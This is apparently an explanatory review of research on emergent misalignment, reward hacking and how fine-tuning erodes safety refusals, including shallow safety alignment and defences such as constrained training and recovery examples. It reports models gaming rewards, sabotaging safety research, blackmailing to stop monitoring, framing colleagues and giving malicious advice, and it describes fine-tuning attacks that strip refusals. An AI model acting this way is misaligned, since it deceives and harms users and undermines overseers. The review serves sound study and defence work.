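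Some evidence suggests that supervised training also determines much of the behaviour of far larger models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied only the supervised stage of post-training. The resulting models closely matched the finished products on tests of alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating at coding tasks. This surprised the team, which warns that the finding may not apply to other model families.

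All the models in *Value Drifts* started as base models, which had not yet been trained to be neutral assistants. Their trajectories mostly show models acquiring stances, and a finished assistant might lose its stances more slowly than a base model acquires them. Still, the results suggest that a developer who fine-tunes a neutral assistant on mostly supportive answers should check its opinions in the first tenth of the run as well as at the end.

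### From bad code to bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment became a research topic in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depends on the context in which the model supplies the flawed code as well as on the code itself.

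Wang and colleagues attribute broad misalignment to the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into separate features, and found a feature that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. On this account, training on bad answers makes the model more like such a character because that is an easy way to make those answers more probable, and the character also behaves badly in other contexts.

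If a few features control so many behaviours, the model might change all at once when they become active. It could equally change gradually, since a feature can be weakly or strongly active.

### The evidence for a sudden turn

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the change in the smallest set-up that would still produce it, a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. *An Emergent Mirage* describes their main finding as a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. The evidence came partly from the adapter itself, which changed direction during training. If v_t is the adapter's vector at step t, its local direction of travel can be compared before and after that step:

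c_t = cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t).

A value of −1 means the adapter is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed direction. A brief rise towards +1 would indicate a turn.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured changes in behaviour and split the total into components. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in this study, style and persona shifted first and alignment deteriorated last, about 97% of the way through training. This loss of alignment made up only about 3% of the total change.

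*An Emergent Mirage* repeated the adapter measurement on Qwen2.5 14B. Rao and colleagues trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge found it both harmful and coherent. The adapter turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the misalignment scores showed no matching change. In the later phases, the adapter measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

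The paper compares the turn at step 200, which occurred in a rank-1 adapter, with misalignment scores from a rank-32 run, and this mismatch weakens the comparison. The comparison also covers one model and only eight questions. It still gives good reason not to treat a turn in the weights as a sign that behaviour has changed.

Noise can also look like a turn. If the movements before and after step t are unrelated, c_t is close to 0 in a high-dimensional space. If the adapter is only jittering around a fixed point, the expected value of c_t is about 0.5, because both differences include the same random displacement at step t. A rise from −1 to 0.5 may therefore mean only that the adapter has stopped making progress. Rao and colleagues left out very small movements to limit this problem.

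The rank-1 set-up may also exaggerate how abrupt the change is. Its larger α would make its early correction about four times the rank-32 adapter's at equal learning rates. Rao and colleagues also gave it twice the learning rate, which makes the difference about eightfold. A transition that takes a few steps in this set-up might take many more in an ordinary one.

### A smoother relationship with training loss

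In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with how well a model had learned its narrow task. They trained Qwen2.5 32B models and Phi-4 with LoRA on data such as risky financial advice and insecure code. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't clearly improve alignment at a similar loss.

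A logarithmic relationship can make misalignment look late even though it has no threshold. Suppose that every halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, and that the loss falls from 1 to 0.125:

| Training loss | Share of the fall in loss | Share of the misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.500 | 57% | 33% |
| 0.250 | 86% | 67% |
| 0.125 | 100% | 100% |

A third of the misalignment appears in the last 14% of the fall in loss, so a plot of misalignment against learning progress would show it accelerating towards the end, even though each halving of the loss had the same effect. However, some of the runs that Zhang and colleagues compared had finished training, so their curves don't rule out a jump within a single run.

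When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice, the model became more misaligned as training went on, and later checkpoints were also less coherent. Supervised training produced misalignment in far fewer steps, which is unsurprising because a demonstration specifies every token of an answer, while a reward is a single number.

They also trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad data. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Insecure code appeared at a slightly lower share of bad data than the other problems. Each point is a finished model, so the results show which measures respond to a small amount of bad data, not the order in which symptoms appear during a run.

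### Does misalignment come after the task?

Schreiber and Goldstein make the most detailed case for a late onset. They trained 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. Each run trained a rank-32 adapter for one pass through 5,400 examples in batches of 128, or about 43 steps. They nearly always used two random seeds.

Their alignment test has 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should". A model completes each one three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores every completion from 0 to 10. The researchers define emergent misalignment as a statistically significant gap between the average scores of the secure-code and insecure-code models:

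Δ = (average after secure code) − (average after insecure code).

Comparing against secure code matters because any fine-tuning can lower the score. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B had a significant gap with both seeds. Three other models had a significant gap with only one seed.

To find the onset, the researchers tested saved checkpoints and worked backwards from the end of the run to the last one without a significant gap. They compared the onset with task learning, measured as the share of the total drop in code security that had already occurred by then. They say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, but most of the steps they list are multiples of four.

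| Model and seed | Final gap | Last step without a significant gap | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, seed 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, seed 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, seed 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Base, seed 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |

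On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by this point. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the new skill without a detectable gap.

"Late" here means late in learning the task, which the models learned quickly, so a late change can still come early in the training steps. The average last safe step is 21 out of about 40. DeepSeek-V3.1, which ended with by far the largest gaps, had passed its last safe checkpoint after a fifth of the steps.

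The statistical test also makes a gradual rise look late. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with a gap of 2.29 and a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 2.29/2.58 = 0.89. A gap therefore had to reach about 1.96 × 0.89 = 1.74 points to count as significant. If it had grown in a straight line from the first step, and the noise had been the same throughout, it would have crossed that level at

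1.74 / 2.29 ≈ 76% of the run,

or about step 30. The reported last safe step is 36, not far from what a steady rise would produce. Misalignment could have been growing all along without being large enough to detect.

DeepSeek-V3.1 itself gives better evidence of a delay. In the run with seed 100, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew quickly. But the checkpoints were four or five steps apart, so the flat part of the curve can include only one or two measurements before step 8.

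Another experiment casts doubt on whether the "safe" checkpoints were free of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3 235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version (52% to 53%) and well above the secure-code version (21% to 27%). The tendency seems to have been present before the ordinary test could detect it. Early stopping made more difference for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, its early-stopped version was misaligned 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure-code version.

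A penalty on internal features may likewise only postpone misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining features linked to misalignment worked for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned with longer training. These longer runs used a constant learning rate instead of the original schedule, which decayed to zero, so the later epochs made larger updates to the model than they otherwise would have.

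### Onset depends on the data and the test

Training on reckless medical advice gave almost the opposite result. All 12 models became misaligned. Eleven had their last safe checkpoint between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein put the average onset at 38.6% of training progress, but for these runs they measured progress by the fall in training loss instead of by task skill. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code, but the step counts clearly show that the onset was early.

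They suggest that medical advice is closer in meaning to the alignment test, which covers safety and harm. A model that has learned to give reckless medical advice will probably complete a sentence about human safety badly. Part of the early misalignment may therefore be the narrow behaviour the model learned, even though the test is meant to measure something broader.

TruthfulQA, which is less closely related to medical recklessness, showed a later onset. Scores got significantly worse in 7 of the 12 medical runs. In the six of these that had a safe checkpoint, an average of 88.1% of the fall in loss had occurred by the last safe checkpoint.

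The measured onset of misalignment can also depend on the choice of test within a single run. When DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was trained on insecure code with seed 200, the last safe checkpoint for truthfulness was step 3, when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task. On the alignment test, no significant gap appeared until after step 36. In a Llama 3.1 70B run, truthfulness declined before the model had learned any measurable part of the task. Truthfulness held until late in the other 11 code runs in which it fell, but these two exceptions are enough to refute a general rule that models master the narrow task first.

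### Do better-aligned models fall further?

Schreiber and Goldstein also report that models with higher initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60).

Much of this correlation could be arithmetic. The loss is the final score F minus the initial score I, so I appears on both sides of the comparison. If the initial and final scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between F − I and I would be

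−σ² / (√2·σ · σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

A model that starts near the top of a scale has more room to drop, so a correlation of −0.60 isn't evidence that good alignment makes a model fragile. Initial alignment doesn't predict the gap between insecure and secure training, which is the better test (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). The researchers acknowledge this and conclude that the pattern probably reflects a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

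The link with model size is stronger but rests on few models. Larger models had larger gaps after both code training (r = 0.67) and medical training (r = 0.90). The two consistent cases after code training were models with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment doesn't generally require that size, however, since smaller models became misaligned after medical training. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues also obtained about 40% misaligned answers from a 14-billion-parameter model.

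### How quickly does training reverse it?

If misalignment is a shallow change, a little good data should undo it. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code GPT-4o on secure code in batches of four, and after 35 steps 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

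*An Emergent Mirage* at first found an even faster recovery. Five steps on 40 examples of safe financial advice sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned when the researchers gave it risky advice again. A small amount of good data seemed to have made the model resistant.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. The original safe data may have taught the model to write long answers of a kind that the judge rarely marked as misaligned, without changing the model's underlying tendencies much.

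This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which came from a different model and different data. Two kinds of good data worked there, one of them from an unrelated subject, so a quirk of a single data set is less likely to explain the result. A matched-length control would still be worth running. Until someone runs one, it's safer to say that a few dozen steps can lower the main misalignment score than to say that they restore the original model.

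### When a model learns to cheat

Reinforcement learning can produce broad misalignment without any examples of bad answers. In *reward hacking*, a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in the company's production coding environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) recounts that models that discovered such hacks went on to behave badly in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users.

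In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B and tracked when it appeared during training. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution could not pass, and the system prompt contained hints about ways to cheat. Most runs lasted 24 steps. They calculated the misalignment score as the average of ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

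Misalignment rose when the model began to hack. It did not rise in runs that never learned to hack, and the number of training steps alone did not explain either hacking or misalignment. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model hacked just as much, but its misalignment stayed close to that of the non-hacking runs. Hacking alone is therefore not enough to cause misalignment. How the model interprets the hacking also seems to matter, as it did with the insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

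The training method helps explain why the rise comes quickly and then stops. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several answers to the same problem. An answer with reward r_i has the *advantage*

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose that a share p of answers hack and that only these earn a reward of 1. In a simple model with one shared tendency to hack, the average push on the log-odds of hacking is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so p itself grows at a rate proportional to

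[p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

Hacking increases about 127 times as fast at p = 50% as at p = 1%, so it starts slowly, spreads rapidly and levels off. Once every answer in a group is a hack, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model stops changing.

In a second set of runs, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Nearly every run was then hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Misalignment rose as the hacking spread, then stayed flat for the rest of training once hacking reached its maximum. Final misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking runs without the documents, so the documents didn't protect the model. The plateau fits the explanation above, because the model had nothing further to learn from the reward. In supervised training on bad answers,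 the loss can keep falling after the model has mastered the task, so misalignment can keep growing.

Other models follow the pattern less closely. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on a similar set-up. With hints in the prompt, all the models learned to hack under most settings, but misalignment was inconsistent. The most misaligned models often framed a colleague, up to 71% of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only a few per cent of Betley and colleagues' questions. In one set of runs, GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned. The researchers published misalignment scores for every checkpoint of only one run and tested the others just after hacking peaked, so we can't tell from most of their results when misalignment began to change.

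The best evidence that broad misalignment begins suddenly comes from reward hacking, where there is a control group and a plausible mechanism. Even there, the abrupt change is probably the spread of cheating, and misalignment rises with it in some models but not in others. For supervised training, the evidence better supports a change that starts early on some datasets and late on others, and no signal in the weights reliably marks when it starts.

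## Whether safety fails because it lies in the first few tokens

Refusals may disappear so quickly because safety training mainly teaches a model to start its answer with "I cannot", so further training only has to change the start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this *shallow safety alignment*, meaning that safety training changed the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, enough to produce a basic refusal.

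Their explanation of fast erosion has three premises:

1. Safety training changes the first few tokens of an answer far more than the later ones.
2. When someone trains the model further, the gradients are largest on those same tokens.
3. A change in the first few tokens is enough to change the rest of the answer.

If all three hold, a few training steps can undo the safety training. There is good evidence that both kinds of training act most strongly on the first few tokens, but it is less clear that changes to those tokens account for all the damage.

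### Where safety training changes a model

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They took the 330 test requests from the 2023 experiments and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working refusals write a harmful answer to each. Both models then read a request x and the first k − 1 tokens of its answer y, and predicted the next token. The difference between their predictions is

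D_k = KL( π_aligned(·|x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(·|x, y_<k) ).

D_k was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. After the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model therefore continues it much as the base model would.

Changing only the opening of an answer can make a model look safe. The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 5.4% when the researchers started its answers with "I cannot fulfill". Presumably it had learned from ordinary text that people who say they can't do something rarely go on to do it.

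Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training might change little after the first few tokens of an answer. If a model gives the target token probability p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A base model gives the opening of a refusal a low probability, so the increase there is large. After "I cannot fulfill", the model already gives a higher probability to the kind of text that follows, so the increase is smaller. Their theorem assumes that p gets close to 1 later in the answer, but in the two Llama models they measured, it levelled off at around 0.5. The increase is then still half its maximum, which explains why early tokens change more than later ones, but not why later ones would hardly change.

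Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let h_t be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Position t contributes to the training gradient through the average of

Cov( h_t, ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t) ).

If the first k tokens determine whether the answer is harmful, no later token affects h_t, so the covariance is zero. Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation. That seems too strong for real models, because all positions share the same weights and training on the first token can therefore change later ones too. The first few tokens also don't determine whether the answer is harmful if the model sometimes starts to comply and then stops.

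The training data may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens.

However, a high D_k at the start isn't specific to safety. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found that D_k declines over the course of the answer for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Turning a base model into an assistant seems to change how it opens any answer. On harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5, so the later tokens had also changed somewhat. Qi and colleagues also point out that KL divergence measures only how much two models differ, and they can differ without either being safer.

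How deep the changes go depends on the training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. The differences due to its safety training extended across the assessment and peaked near the decision. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recounts that some researchers also call safety "shallow" when it depends on a few attention heads or neurons. This sense of the word concerns where safety is located in the network, so it could also apply to a model whose refusals extend deep into its answers.

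### Which tokens fine-tuning changes first

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiments, in batches of 64, and broke down the results by token position. The loss was much higher on the first few tokens, because the chat model gave compliant openings a low probability, and the gradients were much larger there too. After a few steps, the model's predictions had changed most at those positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

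Harmless data can have a similar effect. The first version of the same paper (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) includes runs on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries, and SQL Create Context, where the model turns questions into database queries. A chat model is likely to start with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but these examples go straight to the answer, so the first tokens again have the largest gradients.

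| Training data | ASR before | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps | Share of the rise in the first 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 86% |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% | 90% |

Safety was not measured this early in the 2023 runs on Alpaca and Dolly. Here, nearly all of the damage came at the start, so a developer who tested only once per epoch would have seen a plateau.

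Qi and colleagues suggest that the large updates to friendly openings also change refusing ones. This is plausible, but the size of a gradient measures only how strongly the data push the model to change its prediction of a token, and the damage to refusals could come from a different gradient. With AdamW, large gradients also don't directly produce large steps, so the early tokens would matter mainly by dominating the step's direction.

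### How much of an answer depends on its opening

Suppose a model starts with a refusing token 99% of the time when it gets a harmful request. After a refusing start, 2% of its answers turn out harmful, and after any other start, a share c does. If q is the probability of a refusing start, the overall share of harmful answers is

0.02q + c(1 − q).

Suppose each training step divides the odds of a refusing start by four and changes nothing else. The table shows the result for two values of c, next to the ASR that Qi and colleagues measured.

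| Steps | Refusing start (q) | Harmful if c = 95% | Harmful if c = 57% | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 15% | 10% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 27.9% | 69% | 42% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 93% | 56% | 87.9% |

The whole response changes even though the model continues each kind of opening exactly as before. With c = 95%, the example comes fairly close to the measurements, but this is weak evidence because the curve has an adjustable factor.

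The other value of c comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues gave the original chat model the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after 40. If fine-tuning changed only the opening, the ASR should level off near these rates, but it passed 57% within four steps. Either the training also made the model more likely to continue a harmful answer, or the openings it learned work better than the supplied ones, which another model had written. The premise that the opening decides the rest is therefore only partly right for this model.

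### Protecting the first five tokens

A more direct test is to hold the opening roughly in place while the model trains. For each example, Qi and colleagues' constrained objective minimises

−Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log[ π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t|x, y_<t) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Its effect is easier to see in the gradient. If R is the token's current probability divided by its original probability, the objective multiplies the ordinary gradient at position t by

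w_t = 2 / (1 + R^β_t).

This weight is 1 at the start of training. When a token becomes ten times as probable as it was then, the weight falls to 0.02 for β = 2 but only to 0.89 for β = 0.1. The researchers used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn the later tokens almost freely.

Because the constraint does nothing on the very first step, they also used a *warm-up*, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The 2024 version tests the two measures separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. These are the attack success rates after training:

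| Training data | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On the harmful examples, warm-up alone did not lower the attack success rate, and the constraint produced most of the reduction. The constraint also had to be strong at the start of the answer. With a weak constraint (β = 0.1) at every position, the attack success rate was 86.2% even with warm-up. With a strong constraint (β = 2) at every position, it was 0.5%, but the model could learn very little. Its accuracy after training on GSM8K was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training.

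On SAMSum, by contrast, warm-up alone removed most of the damage, while the constraint alone removed almost none. The harm from this data seems to come from taking full-sized steps at the start, which is close to Kim and colleagues' explanation that large early steps move a model out of its safety basin. Gemma, which Qi and colleagues trained at a quarter of the learning rate, lost hardly any refusals on the harmless sets even without protection.

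The combined method slightly reduces performance on some tasks. Llama's GSM8K accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%, though its SAMSum score fell by less than two points.

*LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) protects the opening by changing the training data. In one version, every training answer starts with "Let's solve this problem." and the prompt gives this opening in advance. The opening is then easy to predict, so it produces little gradient. At test time, the prompts are ordinary. Ordinary training on SAMSum lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 99.4% to 69.1%, while this method lowered it only to 96.7%, with about the same summary quality. The predictions of the model trained this way shifted less than those of the other trained models over the first four tokens and about as much over the next four, as the shallow-alignment account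 would predict.

The constrained objective barely helped when Liu and colleagues tested it, with a safe rate of 69.7%. A missing warm-up could explain this, because Qi and colleagues' constraint also failed on SAMSum without warm-up.

Fine-tuning can also defeat safeguards that protect only the early tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 78.5% when training constrained the early tokens, compared with 87.0% after ordinary training.

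### Teaching the model to refuse later in an answer

If refusals erode quickly because they are shallow, deeper ones should last longer. Qi and colleagues tried to deepen them with *recovery examples*, each consisting of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The loss on such an example is

−log π(r | x, h_≤k).

Half the time k was 0, giving an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers built 256 of these examples and mixed in Alpaca requests with the model's own answers to preserve its other behaviour. After training on this mix, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer following a 40-token harmful opening 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%.

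The deepened model also withstood further training better, especially on harmless data. After training on SAMSum, its ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model. Training on the 100 harmful examples still raised its ASR to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. Some of the improvement may come from extra training on refusals. Training a model for as long on the same refusals, with k always 0, would show how much the depth contributes.

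Deeper refusals can also disappear quickly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training. Given the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the model initially stopped and refused 90% of the time. After about 50 steps of LoRA training on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, it did so only 10% of the time. The test measures refusals in the middle of an answer, so the same model might still have refused at the start. Still, the drop shows that shallowness can't be the only reason refusals are fragile.

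### Falling confidence in refusal words

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* tracks the probabilities of particular tokens over a training run. Wang and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5 7B on the chat model's responses to harmful questions. They picked the 50 tokens whose probability increased most, on average, from the base version to the chat version. These "safety tokens" include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma.

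They then trained the chat model on GSM8K with some harmful examples mixed in. From epoch to epoch, the average probability of the safety tokens on harmful prompts fell along with the share of safe responses.

That doesn't show that one decline caused the other. A model that refuses less often will write "I cannot" less often, so the probability of those words is partly a measure of refusal itself. Training could also have lowered both by changing something earlier in the model's processing, such as whether it treats a request as one to refuse.

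The paper's intervention is better evidence. Wang and colleagues changed the tokens' scores directly while Qwen2.5 7B was writing, with no further training:

| Change to the scores | ASR, safety tokens | ASR, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raised | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Blocked | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Raising the scores made the model refuse almost everything, much as starting the answer with "I cannot fulfill" did. Blocking the tokens raised the attack success rate by only eight points. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens, but the model evidently had other ways to give a safe response. The model also wasn't being trained during these tests, so they can't show what happens during training.

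The proposed safeguard intervenes during training by penalising changes to the safety tokens' probabilities. On a news-classification task with 10% harmful examples, it cut the HarmBench ASR from 95.0% to 13.5%. Singling out the safety tokens seems to contribute little, though. Penalising changes across the whole vocabulary gave 73.0%, and restricting the penalty to the safety tokens gave 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important of them lowered the rate to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the penalty's target, taking part of the target probabilities from the original model reading the answer without the user's prompt. A final adjustment raised the rate slightly.

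### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that has stopped refusing can still represent a request or an answer as harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues interrupted models partway through a harmful answer and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which often made them refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer without the marker, but over 95% of the time with it, even after 500 tokens.

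This partly supports the idea of shallow alignment, because the model refuses at the point where a new answer would begin. But information about the harm must also have been available deep in the old answer. To measure this information, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless conversations using the model's hidden state at the inserted marker. After Gemma 2 9B had been trained on Alpaca for 1,000 steps, the classifier still caught more than 99% of the harmful answers to the test requests at a depth of 100 tokens. This version of Gemma had not been trained in deeper refusals, and even before the Alpaca training it rarely refused by itself that far into a harmful answer.

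*HARC* (2026) describes how a model could still recognise harm but no longer refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, one direction in the hidden states corresponds to harmfulness and another to refusal, and they diverge most in the late layers. Training could weaken the refusal direction without changing the harmfulness direction.

The classifier's success shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. A hundred tokens of a harmful answer are also fairly easy to recognise from the subject matter, so a classifier might work well even on a model with no safety training. Still, the result counts against the idea that safety training leaves nothing useful beyond the first few tokens. Safety behaviour may erode so quickly because further training removes the link between recognising harm and refusing.

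### What the account predicts about speed

If the first few tokens of an answer are the weak point, safety should erode fastest when the training answers begin with tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and most of the erosion should come early. The runs on harmful data and on SAMSum fit this, as does the fast collapse on ten examples. Fraser and colleagues found that models lost much less safety when trained on their own answers, which also fits, since a model already assigns high probability to its own openings.

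The same reasoning implies that the damage should slow as training continues. Once the model gives a new opening token a probability of 0.9, the gradient on that token is only a tenth of its maximum. Yet in the LoRA runs of *When Safety Routing Breaks*, most of the erosion appeared only with longer training. This delay could occur if the model changes gradually and stops refusing only once the change is large enough, but we couldn't have predicted it from the gradient profile alone.

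Recovery is harder to explain by changes in the first few tokens. In the Canadian tests, harmfulness fell in the later epochs even though the data contained no refusals, so no example was making a refusing opening more probable. The account also doesn't explain why broad misalignment appears late in some runs. If a model suggests robbing a bank when someone asks for ways to make money, the problem isn't a lost refusal, because a safe model would answer that question too.

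## Distance, direction and curvature in weight space

Training changes behaviour only by changing the weights, so another way to explain erosion is to ask which weight changes cause it. The damage may depend on distance, with refusals surviving as long as the weights stay close to those of the aligned model. It may depend on direction, if a small move one way does more harm than a large move another. Or the path may be curved, so that training starts in a harmless direction and then bends towards a harmful one.

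Limiting how far the weights move is enough to preserve safety behaviour if the damage depends on distance. If it depends on direction, developers need to block particular updates. If the path curves, checking the first few updates can't establish that the rest of a run is safe.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, studied distance by adding random noise to the weights of four chat models, without training them. For original weights θ and a random direction d̂, they measured

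f(α) = ASR(θ + α·d̂)

at a range of values of α. Some layers have larger weights than others, so they scaled the noise in each layer i to the size of that layer:

d̂_i = (d_i / ‖d_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖.

At α = 0.1, every layer has moved by 10% of its own length.

For small α, the attack success rate stayed at its starting level. At larger α, it rose so steeply that the curve resembles a step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a *safety basin* and found one in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter one. Scores on three MMLU subjects changed more gradually as the noise increased.

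Part of the step could come from the scoring, which used a phrase search on 80 AdvBench requests. At α = ±0.5, Llama 2 wrote gibberish, which a phrase search counts as a successful attack. But at α = −0.25, the model solved an arithmetic problem correctly and also complied fluently with a request about computer viruses, so it stopped refusing before it stopped writing coherently. It still refused at α = +0.25 on the same line, so the edge of the basin was closer in the negative direction.

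The basin also depends on the prompt. Peng and colleagues summarise each basin with a score called VISAGE, the average of (100 − ASR) for α between −0.5 and 0.5. Removing the system prompt from one version of Mistral cut its score from 74.1 to 20.8, although the weights were the same.

They tested whether the score predicts erosion by fine-tuning two of the models on harmful examples. Llama 2, with a VISAGE score of 85.3, reached an ASR of 85.2% after training on ten examples and 95.4% after 100. Vicuna, with a score of 73.3 (another table in the paper gives 77.4), reached 89.2% and 96.7%. The model with the lower score had the higher ASR both times, as predicted, but there are only two models, the gaps are small, and Vicuna refused slightly less before fine-tuning.

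Finally, they saved a checkpoint after each epoch of training on 100 harmful examples and placed them on the line from the first weights to the last. Each epoch took the model further from the start, and the run ended outside the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the data, the model stayed inside, with an ASR of 0.2% after ten epochs. The model's position relative to the basin explains little about why it lost or kept its safety, because the basin is defined as the region where the model is still safe.

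### Fine-tuning breaks refusals at a much shorter distance

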